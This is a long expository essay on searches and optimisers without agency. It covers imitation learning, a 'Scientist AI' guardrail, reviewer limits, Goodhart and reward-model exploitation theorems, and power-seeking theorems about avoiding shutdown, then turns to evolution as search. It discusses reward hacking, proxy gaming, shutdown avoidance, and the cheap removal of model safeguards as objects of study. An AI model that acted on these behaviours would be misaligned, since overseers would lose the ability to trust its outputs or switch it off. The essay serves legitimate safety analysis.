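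Cohen and Hutter defend imitation on the grounds that the human behaviour it copies is safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A program that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human, so training pushes it away from such behaviour.

They apply this to several objections. One is that "achieve the goal perfectly" may be a simpler rule for a network to learn than "achieve the goal as a person would". They answer that a system clever enough to take over the world could surely tell the difference, since even the most careful human work in its training data looks nothing like a takeover. Another is that a network that can imitate planning may have to contain a dangerous planner. They reply that such a planner could work out which emails to send without sending them. A third is that the network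 might continue a story about a superintelligent machine. They respond that the human author it was imitating wouldn't know how to take over the real world, so the story wouldn't contain a plan that worked.

This argument is strong when applied to a single faithful imitation. However, a human programmer could easily write Veedrac's three-step program, and a thousand fast imitators in a loop might do things that no individual has ever done. The argument also stops applying if a company then rewards the imitator for solving problems that people can't.

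In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and several colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains observations without acting on the world. They think that imitating people is itself risky, because a good imitation might acquire human goals. One part of their system generates theories that could explain the data, and the other uses these theories to answer questions, with probabilities to show how uncertain the answers are. The system could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high.

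The design addresses a problem Gwern raises in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An oracle rewarded for accuracy over many questions could improve its record by manipulating users into asking easy ones, or by making the world simpler and more predictable. A system that judges theories only by how well they explain existing data has no such incentive.

But anyone with access to a good Scientist AI could ask it how likely each possible action was to achieve some goal, and then have another program carry out the best one. This would change the last instruction in Karnofsky's sketch from reporting the best action back to carrying it out. The guardrail would help to control such agents, but it would need a definition of harm, which could omit as much as any other criterion. It would also need a very low threshold for the acceptable probability of harm. If an agent took 10,000 independent actions,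 each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

### When the answer is what the user wanted

Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that even a tool that understands its users perfectly and contains no agent could be dangerous. He thinks the basic problem is the power a superintelligent system would confer, whether people or machines use it. Deep knowledge of nature has good and bad uses that nobody can fully separate. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to modern medicine and electronics but also to nuclear weapons.

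Nielsen asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill most of humanity. If there is, a powerful search for scientific truths may find it long before people would have. Some people would want to use it. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to end the world with chemical and biological weapons, but its attacks had limited success. Nielsen fears that AI will make such groups more competent.

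Developers can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen expects others to remove the safeguards. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to make an openly available model much more helpful for creating pandemic agents. Nielsen also thinks "understand reality" is a fairly clear target for a search, whereas people will never agree exactly which truths are too dangerous to reveal.

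He thinks the best objection is that society can protect itself in other ways, such as controlling laboratory equipment or screening orders for genetic material. This approach has worked for thousands of inventions, but he doubts that institutions could adapt fast enough to a sudden jump in what individuals can do. Whether he is right depends on facts that nobody yet knows, including whether a cheap recipe exists and whether defences would be equally cheap.

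Nielsen shows that keeping AI systems as tools isn't enough for safety. The distinction between tools and agents is still useful, because a tool at least doesn't add a dangerous agent to the people who might misuse the knowledge.

### What a reviewer can check

The case for tools depends on people reading the output and rejecting bad proposals. This works best when a proposal is much easier to check than to find. A machine may need half a million tries to open the plain twenty-switch lock, but anyone can check the result by turning the handle. Similarly, a simple program can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, however strange the search that found it. A commenter on Armstrong's essay *Tools versus agents* proposes an oracle that is given only some axioms and the statement to be proved, and that resets after each problem. Another commenter replies that such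 a system would be more useful if it also had information about physics, and potentially very dangerous if it had enough information about people.

Checking a proposal can also be about as hard as finding it. Yudkowsky says that if Deep Blue recommends moving a pawn, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. He also imagines an oracle that prints a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and says that people couldn't verify how the protein would fold. Checking the fold is easier now, because programs can predict the shapes of many proteins and a laboratory can make the protein and examine it. But it would still take about ten years to learn whether the protein harms patients ten years after treatment.

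Armstrong thinks that reviewers of complicated plans would depend on the tool's own summaries. A disastrous plan would consist of steps like running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, with no explicit instruction to kill all humans. People also can't choose a good method of summarising by comparing the summaries it produces, because they don't know what the underlying plans would do. Armstrong accepts that spot checks would help a little.

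He also argues that the search would favour plans that nobody stops. A plan to kill everybody one at a time would fail because people would give up on it after the first few deaths, so the tool wouldn't propose it. This is an advantage over an agent. But the remaining plans would be ones that people don't want to stop, at least until it is too late.

How serious this is depends on what the tool's score measures. Suppose one hospital plan would save 90 patients but has only a 10% chance of being accepted, while another would save 60 and is certain to be accepted. If the tool scores plans by what would happen if people carried them out, the first ranks higher, by 90 to 60. If it scores them by what will happen when it displays them, the second ranks higher, by 60 to an expected 9, and the tool can raise a plan's score by making the plan sound better. A commenter quoted in Yudkowsky's reply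 gives an example of this second way of scoring, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease and the tool answers that death is certain and near. That answer scores well because the patient reads it and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

Drexler argues that advice optimised for its results when followed need not be optimised to persuade anyone to follow it. This answers Armstrong's worry if designers score advice by those results. Drexler adds that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. A company that keeps whichever version of an advice tool its customers like best is searching for persuasive advice, whatever score the tool uses internally.

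A simple calculation shows how much review can achieve. If the reviewer approves every safe plan,

odds of harm after review = odds before review × share of harmful plans the reviewer misses

Suppose a reviewer approves every harmless plan and mistakenly approves 1% of the harmful ones. If 900 out of 1,000 plans are harmful, the reviewer approves 100 harmless plans and 9 harmful ones, so about 8% of the approved plans are harmful. If 999 are harmful, the reviewer approves one harmless plan and about ten harmful ones, so about 91% of the approved plans are harmful. The reviewer also has to read about 91 plans for each approval, up from about nine.

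This assumes that the search doesn't adapt to the reviewer. If the tool learns from each rejection, the reviewer's feedback guides its search, much as the display did on the twenty-switch lock. But the display showed how many switches were actually in the right position, while the reviewer can only report whether a plan looks safe.

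## What theorems show about strong selection

A reviewer who reports whether a plan looks safe measures its safety with some error, and most criteria are similarly imperfect measures of what people want. Selecting harder on an imperfect measure can help, make no difference or do harm, depending on what is wrong with the measure. The usual warning, Goodhart's law (named after the economist Charles Goodhart), is therefore too strong if taken literally, since it holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Mathematicians have worked out some of the main cases. Other theorems describe how a procedure would behave under all the scorings somebody might have given it. Neither kind of result requires the procedure to be an agent.

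### Random errors

Suppose an institute ranks possible treatments by a cheap laboratory test. Each treatment has a true value V, which nobody can see, and the test shows

U = V + X

where X is an error. V and X are independent, and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average treatment is therefore worth 0.

The best of 100 treatments scores about 3.5 on average. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of that score, and the winner's value is about 1.8. The best of a million treatments scores about 6.9 and has a value of about 3.4. Anyone who took the scores literally would be more disappointed by the second winner, because the gap between score and value has grown from 1.8 to 3.4, even though the second winner is nearly twice as good as the first.

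A perfect test would have found treatments worth 2.5 and 4.9, so the errors reduced the institute's gain by about 30% in both cases. The chance that the winner is worse than an average treatment falls as the search grows. With N candidates it is 1 in N + 1, which is about 1% for a hundred candidates and about one in a million for a million. If the test's errors are three times as spread out, the treatment chosen from a million is worth only 1.5, but that is still better than one chosen from a hundred with the same test.

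### Heavy tails

This reassuring result depends on large errors being extremely rare. Many real quantities, including financial returns, have *heavy tails*, meaning that the probability of exceeding a given value falls more slowly than any exponential as that value grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that selection can stop working when errors have heavy tails.

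Suppose the treatments' values are still normally distributed, but the error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x². One treatment in 100 then has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. If the institute keeps every treatment that scores above a pass mark of 3, 10 or 100, it keeps about 17%, 1% or 0.01% of them, respectively. The table compares the results with those of the test with normally distributed error when the institute keeps the same shares.

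| Share kept | Average value with normal errors | Average value with heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.01% | 2.8 | 0.02 |

No treatment has a true value anywhere near 100, so every treatment that scores 100 does so because of a freak error. An error that large can produce the score whatever the treatment's true value, so the treatments that score 100 are hardly better than a random sample.

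Under the theorem's assumptions, as the pass mark rises, the average value of the candidates that pass approaches the average for all candidates. Value and error must be independent, and value must have a finite mean. The error must also be *subexponential*, which is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed and means that when two independent errors have a huge sum, one of them nearly always accounts for most of it. Value must have a much lighter tail than the error. If both had the same heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, the symmetry argument would still apply, and a winner would on average be worth half its score. Heavy-tailed errors may therefore do much less damage in a field where a few ideas are enormously better than the rest.

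A companion theorem covers the normal case. If the error is independent of value and has a tail thinner than any exponential, and if value has a finite mean but no upper limit, then stricter selection raises the average value without limit.

The heavy-tailed theorem predicts that failed selection wastes the search rather than causing a catastrophe, because the institute ends up with treatments only as good as ones chosen at random. A random choice is fairly safe when the options are a language model's ordinary answers, but it could be lethal when they include every mixture of chemicals that a doctor could inject.

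Kwa and colleagues focus on a common way of training language models. Developers reward a model for answers that a second model, trained on people's ratings, scores highly. They also penalise it for drifting from its original behaviour. They measure this drift by *KL divergence*, which is large when the trained model often does things the original hardly ever did. Developers hope that a model that stays close to its original behaviour can't exploit many errors in the reward.

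With heavy-tailed rewards, this can fail. Suppose the original model's rewards have the same 1/x² tail as the errors in the laboratory test. If one in every thousand of the new model's answers has a reward above a million, its average reward is at least about 1,000, yet it has drifted by only about 0.03 bits. If instead one in a million has a reward above a billion, the average is just as high, but the drift is only about 0.00004 bits. The average reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while the model behaves almost exactly as before and is hardly more useful. This result doesn't require value and error to be independent. It shows only that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that training may well find different ones.

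Independence matters a great deal for the other results. In one of their examples, treatments with a true value between −1 and 1 get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, while the test measures all the others perfectly. The test is right on average at every level of value, and it has no heavy tails. But an excellent treatment can score 10 only if it really is worth 10, which is ten standard deviations above average. A mediocre one needs an error of about 9, which is only four and a half. Mediocre treatments therefore take nearly all the top places, and the average value of those that pass levels off at 1, however high the pass mark. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but treatments worth nearly 1 need slightly less luck than the rest, so they come to dominate.)

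Kwa and colleagues report that the reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, but that the independence assumption "seems to be violated in practice".

### Attributes that the proxy omits

In the heavy-tailed example, a high score gives the institute almost no information about a treatment's value. Search can also do harm if it raises the score by using up something people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a world with several attributes that people want more of. These attributes compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of the attributes.

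The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four amounts. Users have limited attention, so in the model the squares of the four amounts can add up to no more than 100.

Suppose that no amount can fall below zero, and that revenue and engagement start at 3 each while diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. The designers tell the system to maximise a proxy, revenue plus engagement, and it gradually shifts resources towards those two. The total rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four amounts are 5. But the proxy is then only 10 and can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero.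 The proxy is now 14.1, and so is the total, which is well below its starting value.

Under the theorem's conditions, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, utility eventually drops below any chosen level. The theorem assumes that raising any attribute always increases people's utility and always uses resources. The proxy must omit at least one attribute and rise with each one it includes, and the optimiser must eventually push the proxy as high as the resources allow. The theorem also requires *compactness*, which roughly means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or takes utility below the chosen level. Diminishing returns, along with some technical conditions on how the attributes combine, guarantee compactness.

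In the proof, a state is acceptable if its utility is at or above some level, which can be set anywhere. Among the acceptable states, one has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly in that state, and spending the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, raises the proxy score. The new state can't be acceptable, because it scores higher than any acceptable state can. An optimiser that pushes the proxy as high as possible must therefore end up outside the acceptable states. The proof doesn't depend on how the optimiser works, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the result holds for any algorithm.

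This result is the best formal support for the part of step 3 that attributes the harm to omissions in the criterion. It also fits the Latin lessons, since spreading them over the week would have meant more journeys. It applies only when the omitted attributes depend on something the search also uses. A program looking for a proof in formal logic, for example, can ignore human health without harming it.

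Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two precautions help. The first is to make the optimiser hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a real gain, but somebody has to know what to hold constant. The second is to revise the proxy regularly so that it always includes the attributes people would currently benefit from most. This guarantees improvement as long as the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. In the example, the designers would start with revenue and engagement and stop the system when all four attributes reached 5.

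A search in a model doesn't offer this opportunity, because no one sees the good states it passes through. The designers see only the last state, with diversity and well-being at zero, which they can accept or reject.

An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) gives a similar result for agents in a universe divided into regions. An agent that doesn't care about a region will take its resources whenever that helps elsewhere, and one that does care will still take them if the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds this unsurprising and adds that designers choose each region's weight, so they could give the human region a large one and resources would flow into it. This is a fair reply to a model in which one number represents everything about humanity. It works less well for the recommendation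 system, where four separate things matter and no weight on revenue or engagement will protect the other two.

### Shuffling the scores

Different theorems are relevant to the other part of step 3, the claim that harmful means often work. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards make it optimal to keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removes the requirement that the choices be optimal.

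Suppose a machine can end up in one of four states: switched off, in the library, in the garden or at the harbour. There are 24 ways to assign the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states, and the machine always goes to the state with the highest score. Shutdown has the highest score in 6 of the 24 assignments, so the machine avoids it in the other 18, or three quarters of them.

The proof works by swapping scores. If shutdown wins under some scoring, exchanging shutdown's score with the library's makes the library win. The same works for the garden and the harbour, so each scoring that leads to shutdown has three counterparts that avoid it, and no two scorings share a counterpart. Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure *retargetable* if rearranging its settings in this way redirects it from one set of outcomes to another. If n different rearrangements always do this, and the resulting settings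 are all permissible and distinct, then at least n times as many settings favour the second set as favour the first.

The machine can tend to avoid shutdown without maximising anything. If it always went to the outcome with the lowest score, it would still avoid shutdown in 18 cases out of 24. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the machine uses no scores. It reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death in a video game only if the number is 1.

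The theorem can also apply to a procedure that ignores its scores. One that picks an outcome at random avoids shutdown three quarters of the time under every scoring, because three of the four outcomes are something else. The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always shuts down, because rearranging the scores can't change what it does. Turner and Tadepalli call such a procedure "stubborn".

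The theorem therefore supports step 4, that the argument requires no wants or foresight. It gives much less support to conclusions about harm. Nothing in the example makes the machine going to the harbour worse for people than the machine being switched off, and it can get there without disempowering anyone.

Turner and Tadepalli connect retargetability with the power of a search. In the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player who leaves the first room can reach far more screens than one who stays, so a perfect planner would leave under most ways of scoring the final screen. But an early learning program called DQN explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room, however its designers distribute points among the treasures, so nobody can retarget it to the rest of the game. A later system, Go-Explore, can probably be retargeted because it explores much better. Turner and Tadepalli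 speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to retarget, and in 2022 they thought existing agents were safe only because those agents couldn't learn complicated enough sequences of actions.

### How to count outcomes

The three quarters in the example came from treating shutdown as one outcome and everything else as three. Thorstad's Dreamland Problem shows how much the result depends on how outcomes are counted. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the machine can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has twelve states, there are now fifteen outcomes, and the top score falls in Dreamland 80% of the time, so the same kind of counting predicts that most machines will enter Dreamland.

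Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two options. They can accept the prediction, but then telling machines about Dreamland would easily remove the danger. Or they can say that a sophisticated machine would see no important difference between one sheep and the next, but then they have to discuss how machines evaluate outcomes, rather than just count the outcomes.

The second option is more plausible. A criterion that counts paperclips gives every state in Dreamland the same score, so a scoring that ranks one sheep above everything else isn't realistic. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can allow for this, because the rearranged settings need only stay within a chosen set of permissible ones. But somebody has to choose and justify that set. The same problem arose with the baseline measure for optimisation power and in the dispute over what "most plans" means.

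Another of Thorstad's examples has the same structure as the four-outcome machine. A man meets an old lady and can help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Helping ranks highest morally. A random shuffle of the moral ranking puts something other than helping at the top three times in four. But this does not show that a reasonably decent man is likely to harm her, because his values have not been shuffled.

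This is a convincing objection to treating the three quarters as a probability. Real designers choose scores for a reason, and the theorem assumes nothing about their reasons or competence. The count might still be a rough guide if their choice of score were unrelated to shutdown. Somebody who asks for paperclips, for example, has probably not thought about what the machine should do when people want to switch it off. Thorstad answers that the difficulty of choosing a good reward has to be argued for, and he is right that these theorems don't show it.

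Thorstad also thinks the theorems don't support a prediction of catastrophe, since they show only that keeping options open is useful. In the 2021 theorem, *power* means the ability to achieve a range of goals, and a machine that regards shutdown as the best outcome can shut itself down without contradicting the theorem. He also cites work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggesting that disempowering people might reduce a system's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

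Some of Thorstad's criticisms apply more to agents than to a bare search. He objects that the theorems assume a machine clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to weigh the reasons against doing so. Applied to a bare search, this objection amounts to a suggestion about what the search criterion should include.

He suggests something like this in response to Benson-Tilsen and Soares. A system could estimate the probability that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, then multiply the act's utility by that probability. Suppose one plan is worth 1,000 and has a 1% chance of being judged non-catastrophic, while another is worth 60 and has a 95% chance. Their adjusted scores are 10 and 57, so the second wins. The idea is sensible, but the estimate is itself a proxy. If the system mistakenly gives the first plan a 90% chance, its score rises to 900. A search through a million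 plans is quite likely to find such mistakes, especially if the most harmful plans are also the hardest to judge.

### Turner's reservations

Turner later became uneasy about how people used these results. In a blog post with the same title as the 2022 paper, he says he still finds the theorems informative about decision-makers that care about particular things, such as how many diamonds there are. But he thinks the usual worries about "utility maximization" are subtly misguided, and he hesitated to share the paper for fear of reinforcing them. He also says the 2021 paper strongly makes the mistake of treating reward as what a trained system pursues.

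This matters because reward plays different roles in different procedures. When a program tests a million timetables and prints the best one, the score directly determines the result. But a network trained by reward may develop a different goal or no particular goal, so swapping two rewards during training may not swap what the trained network does. Turner and Tadepalli had already acknowledged this gap in 2022. They speculated that different rewards would produce different internal goals, much as altering a person's reward circuitry would presumably change their priorities, but they didn't prove it. Turner's reservation is therefore a weak objection to theorems about direct search, but a substantial objection to using them to predict the goals of large trained networks.

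In 2024 he went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, writing that the field of AI alignment is partly founded on "fundamentally confused ideas". The essay mainly criticises counting arguments that trained systems will be deceptive.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

A criterion can also omit losses that fall on people other than the agent. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that stop when they run out of resources. They never bear any losses beyond that point, but the people they work for may have to.

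The paper gives the example of an assistant whose user will leave if dissatisfied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious answer is worth 1 to both of them. A bold answer has a 90% chance of being worth 3 to both, but otherwise does the user 50 units of damage and ends the conversation. If the assistant can lose only 2 units, the bold answer is worth 2.5 to it on average, but −2.3 to the user. The paper is about agents, but a search that scores answers by their average value to the assistant would also pick the bold one.

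The theorem about omitted attributes assumes that the proxy leaves something out. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) asserts that nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. Even if that is true, it satisfies only one of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also assumes that the omitted attributes compete with those in the proxy and that the search pushes the proxy close to its maximum.

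None of these theorems shows that any real criterion meets its assumptions. To check whether a drug test or a reviewer's approval meets them, somebody would have to measure how large the errors get and whether the worst candidates have the largest errors in their favour.

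## Evolution as a search without an agent

Natural selection is the main evidence that a powerful search needs neither agency nor intelligence. It has operated for nearly four billion years and has produced eyes and brains without any mind directing it. Unlike the idealised searches that the theorems describe, it is a real process that biologists can study.

### Variation, inheritance and selection

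In evolution, the states being searched are genomes, the inherited instructions for building organisms. Copying errors produce new genomes, and sex produces more by reshuffling the genes of two parents. The criterion, which nobody specified, is how many descendants an organism leaves compared with others around it. Because offspring inherit their parents' genomes, each round of testing starts from genomes that passed the previous round.

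Without reliable copying, selection can't accumulate improvements. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay comparing markets with evolution, gives corporations as an example. Companies vary and the bad ones go bankrupt, but a successful company can't copy itself as a bacterium can. If it founds a new firm, that firm may lack whatever made the original successful. This would explain why the average company seems little more efficient than one of 50 years ago, apart from gains from new technology.

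Evolution has no foresight. A mutation tends to spread if it helps its bearers now, and being part of something that would be useful ten thousand generations later does not help it spread. Nothing in the process represents a goal or compares the expected effects of actions, so evolution is not an agent in the sense used here.

Natural selection isn't like shaking atoms in a box, because although mutations happen by chance, which of them last does not depend on chance alone. Yudkowsky makes this distinction in *Optimization* in response to people who object that shaken atoms would never form a rabbit, which he accepts.

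### The weasel program

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a small program for *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) to show how much difference this makes. Its target is a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL", which has 28 characters including spaces. Each character can be one of 26 letters or a space, which gives 27^28 possible strings, or about 10^40, so finding the line is a 133-bit result.

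The program starts with a random string and makes copies of it with occasional random errors. It keeps the copy most like the target and repeats the process with that one. Dawkins reported three runs, which took 43, 64 and 41 generations. He didn't say how many copies the program made each time, but with a hundred per generation the first run would have tested 4,300 strings, making it about 3 × 10^36 times as efficient as random sampling.

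The program succeeds for the same reason as the machine that opened the lock with a display. Each correct character raises the score by itself, so the program doesn't have to guess all 28 at once, which would be practically impossible.

Dawkins warned that his weasel program is misleading, because it compares every string with a distant ideal and evolution has no long-term goal. A string with half its letters right scores well because it resembles a line that the program already contains, whereas half an eye has to be useful to the animal that has it. The program assumes that intermediate states score well, and shows what cumulative selection can do in that case.

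It seems reasonable to assume that eyes could evolve through small steps that were each an improvement. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger (1994) started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells and worked out a path to an eye like a fish's, in which every small change made the image sharper. The path took 1,829 steps of 1% each. They calculated that a population could complete it in under 400,000 generations, even with deliberately pessimistic assumptions about selection.

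### How many states evolution has visited

Peter Crockford and colleagues (2023) used the history of photosynthesis to estimate that between 10^39 and 10^40 cells have ever lived, which happens to be close to the number of possible strings in Dawkins's example. If each of those cells had produced one random string of 28 characters, the chance that at least one matched the line about the weasel would be between 8% and 57%. With that many trials, luck alone could plausibly find a target that takes about 130 bits to specify.

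Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so there are 20^100 possible chains of length 100, or about 10^130. David Dryden and colleagues (2008) estimated that life has tried between 4 × 10^21 and 4 × 10^43 sequences. Even the higher figure is less than one in 10^86 of the possibilities.

Dryden and colleagues think it plausible that life has already tried every kind of protein that works differently. Many amino acids can replace one another without much effect, and if only two classes of them mattered, the number of meaningfully different chains would fall to about 10^30. This view probably overstates how much life has tried, since some positions in a protein need one particular amino acid. But working proteins are also much more common than one would expect from the figure of 10^130. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about six trillion random proteins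 in a laboratory and looked for any that would bind to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They estimated that about one in 10^11 did, so finding one is a 37-bit result.

The number of visits also doesn't show how they are spread out. Evolution searches its immediate surroundings thoroughly and reaches distant states mostly through nearer ones that spread first. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million DNA bases in its genome and miscopies each of them roughly once in ten billion cell divisions. A flask in which ten billion new cells form will therefore contain about one error at every position, and in a few generations the bacteria produce nearly every genome that differs from the original by one base. But a cell with two particular errors at once appears only about once in 10^21 divisions.

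### How much selection can achieve in a generation

Since the 1950s biologists have tried to work out how fast such a search can go. A new gene variant can replace an old one only if bearers of the old one die or fail to reproduce. From this, J. B. S. Haldane (1957) calculated that a typical replacement requires about 30 times as many deaths or failures to reproduce as there are members of the population at any one time. If selection removes a tenth of each generation, one replacement can occur about every 300 generations.

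Motoo Kimura (1961) expressed a similar argument in bits. He estimated that the ancestors of mammals had gained about 0.29 bits per generation, or roughly 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit he first published in 1995 on how much information a species can gain per generation. If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, the limit in the long run is about log2(N/2) bits per generation, because only two of the N can replace their parents. With four offspring, the limit is 1 bit. He counts only information that appears in bodies and behaviour. For example, a species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed has gained 1 bit.

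In practice the rate should be lower. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and gives its owners 20% more offspring. Such an organ would almost never appear all at once, so he divides it into ten stages of 4 bits, each adding 2% more offspring. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population, so the whole organ takes 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation.

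David MacKay (1999) had reached a very different answer for species that reproduce sexually. Suppose a genome has 10,000 positions, each of them good or bad at random, and an organism's fitness is the number of good ones. The standard deviation between individuals is then 50. If only the fitter half survive, they average about 40 more good positions than their generation as a whole. Reshuffling the genes restores much of the variation, so the next generation can make a similar gain. MacKay found that such a population gains bits per generation in proportion to the square root of its genome size. A population without sex soon consists of near copies and has to wait for new mutations, so it gains only about 1 bit per generation.

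Worden calls the assumption that good positions add up "absurd". He says that cells depend on chains of chemical reactions, and that if one enzyme in a chain doesn't work, the others are useless. MacKay's organisms are like the earlier lock with a display, whereas the enzymes are closer to the plain lock. Worden's argument is a good reason to doubt that any species gains thousands of bits per generation. But "absurd" goes too far, because many traits, such as height, depend on a great many genes with small and roughly additive effects.

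Yudkowsky (2007) erred on the same disputed point in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. He argued that every harmful mutation eventually causes one death. A mutation that always kills disappears at once, while one that kills one bearer in ten thousand spreads to about ten thousand bearers before it causes a death. He estimated that mammals get about 1 bit of selection per generation and miscopy each DNA base about once in a hundred million times. He concluded that selection can protect at most 100 million meaningful bases from decay. At 2 bits per base, everything that specifies a human being would fit into 25 megabytes.

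He then wrote a simulation to check this and got a different result. He added a note to the post asking people not to cite the calculation. According to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this debate, the mistake was to overlook that a single death can remove many mutations, even if each mutation leads to one death. Suppose animals carry 1,000 slightly harmful mutations on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. If the worse half die, those animals will have carried a mean of about 1,025. On this reasoning, the amount of DNA that selection can protect rises with the inverse *square* of the error rate, which gives 10^16 bases, millions of times more than the human genome contains. That figure is no more realistic than the first, since it assumes that selection always removes exactly the right half.

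Phil Goetz found a related confusion in the claim that evolution is limited to 1 bit per generation. Learning which of two arbitrary groups is fitter on average provides 1 bit, whereas learning whether each organism is in the fitter or less fit half of the population provides about one bit per organism. Not all of this information ends up in the genes of later generations, but logic clearly doesn't limit the whole species to 1 bit.

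The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He imagined a programmer who can correct only K bits of a program, while many other bits appear at random or follow from earlier ones. Far more than K bits of the finished program could still be useful. Similarly, more of a genome can matter than the amount selection is able to put into it.

The most general result so far is in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, by Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022). They measure how far the outcomes of evolution with selection differ from those of mutation and chance alone, which serve as the baseline that any count of bits needs. They prove that the gain per generation can't exceed the population size times a measure of how much fitness varies within the population, or twice that if selection acts on both parents. The limit can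 therefore be much higher in a large population.

Kimura and Worden got stricter limits because they ignored chance. According to Hledík and colleagues, strong selection is wasteful because much of it makes a gene spread faster rather than making it more likely to eventually take over the population. Weak selection on many genes needs much less variation in fitness per bit. In one of their simulations, a population of only 40 maintained 88 bits across 1,000 genes, with a barely noticeable bias at each one.

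Luck also limits the benefit of stronger selection. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) models populations in which success depends partly on genes and partly on random noise, and evolution is fastest at an intermediate setting of the model. In the version with sexual reproduction, too much noise stops progress on the model's timescale. Asexual populations always evolve faster than sexual ones in this model, which is the opposite of MacKay's result. These conclusions therefore depend heavily on what each model assumes about inheritance.

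### Evolution and engineers

Evolution is far more efficient than random sampling. If Kimura's estimate of 100 million bits is roughly right, its efficiency by the measure used for the lock is a number with about 30 million digits.

Evolution is slow and wasteful compared with engineers. Yudkowsky admits that nobody can build a butterfly yet, but says that engineers are catching up fast while using vastly less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species. He also quotes the biologist Cynthia Kenyon as saying that one graduate student can do in an hour what evolution couldn't do in a billion years. By his count, evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel only three times.

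Engineers can discard a design while it is still on paper, borrow a part from an unrelated machine, and change ten things at once because they understand how the ten fit together. Evolution mostly has to proceed by small changes that each do little harm. For example, a nerve from the giraffe's brain to its voice box runs down the neck, around an artery near the heart, and back up. The detour was short in the giraffe's fishlike ancestors and grew a little at a time. No single small mutation moves the nerve to the other side of the artery, so the search is stuck in the same way as the timetabling program that moves only one lesson at a time.

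### Bacteria under observation

Bacteria breed quickly enough for people to observe them evolving. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical cells. They live on a small amount of glucose, in a liquid that also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations evolved the ability to use citrate, though billions of mutations had occurred in each. By generation 31,500, one population could use it, and its numbers rose sharply.

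Lenski's group had frozen samples along the way, so Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) could rerun the experiment from different points. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among 9 trillion descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples were more likely to produce them. Some earlier mutation had apparently made citrate use more likely to evolve, but that later benefit cannot have been why the mutation persisted.

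*E. coli* evolved the ability to use citrate much more quickly under a different selection criterion. Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues (2016) grew the bacteria in conditions where using citrate was an immediate and large advantage, and got citrate users in as few as 12 generations. The long wait in Lenski's laboratory therefore depended on what the bacteria stood to gain from the intermediate steps, and doesn't measure how hard citrate use was to reach in general.

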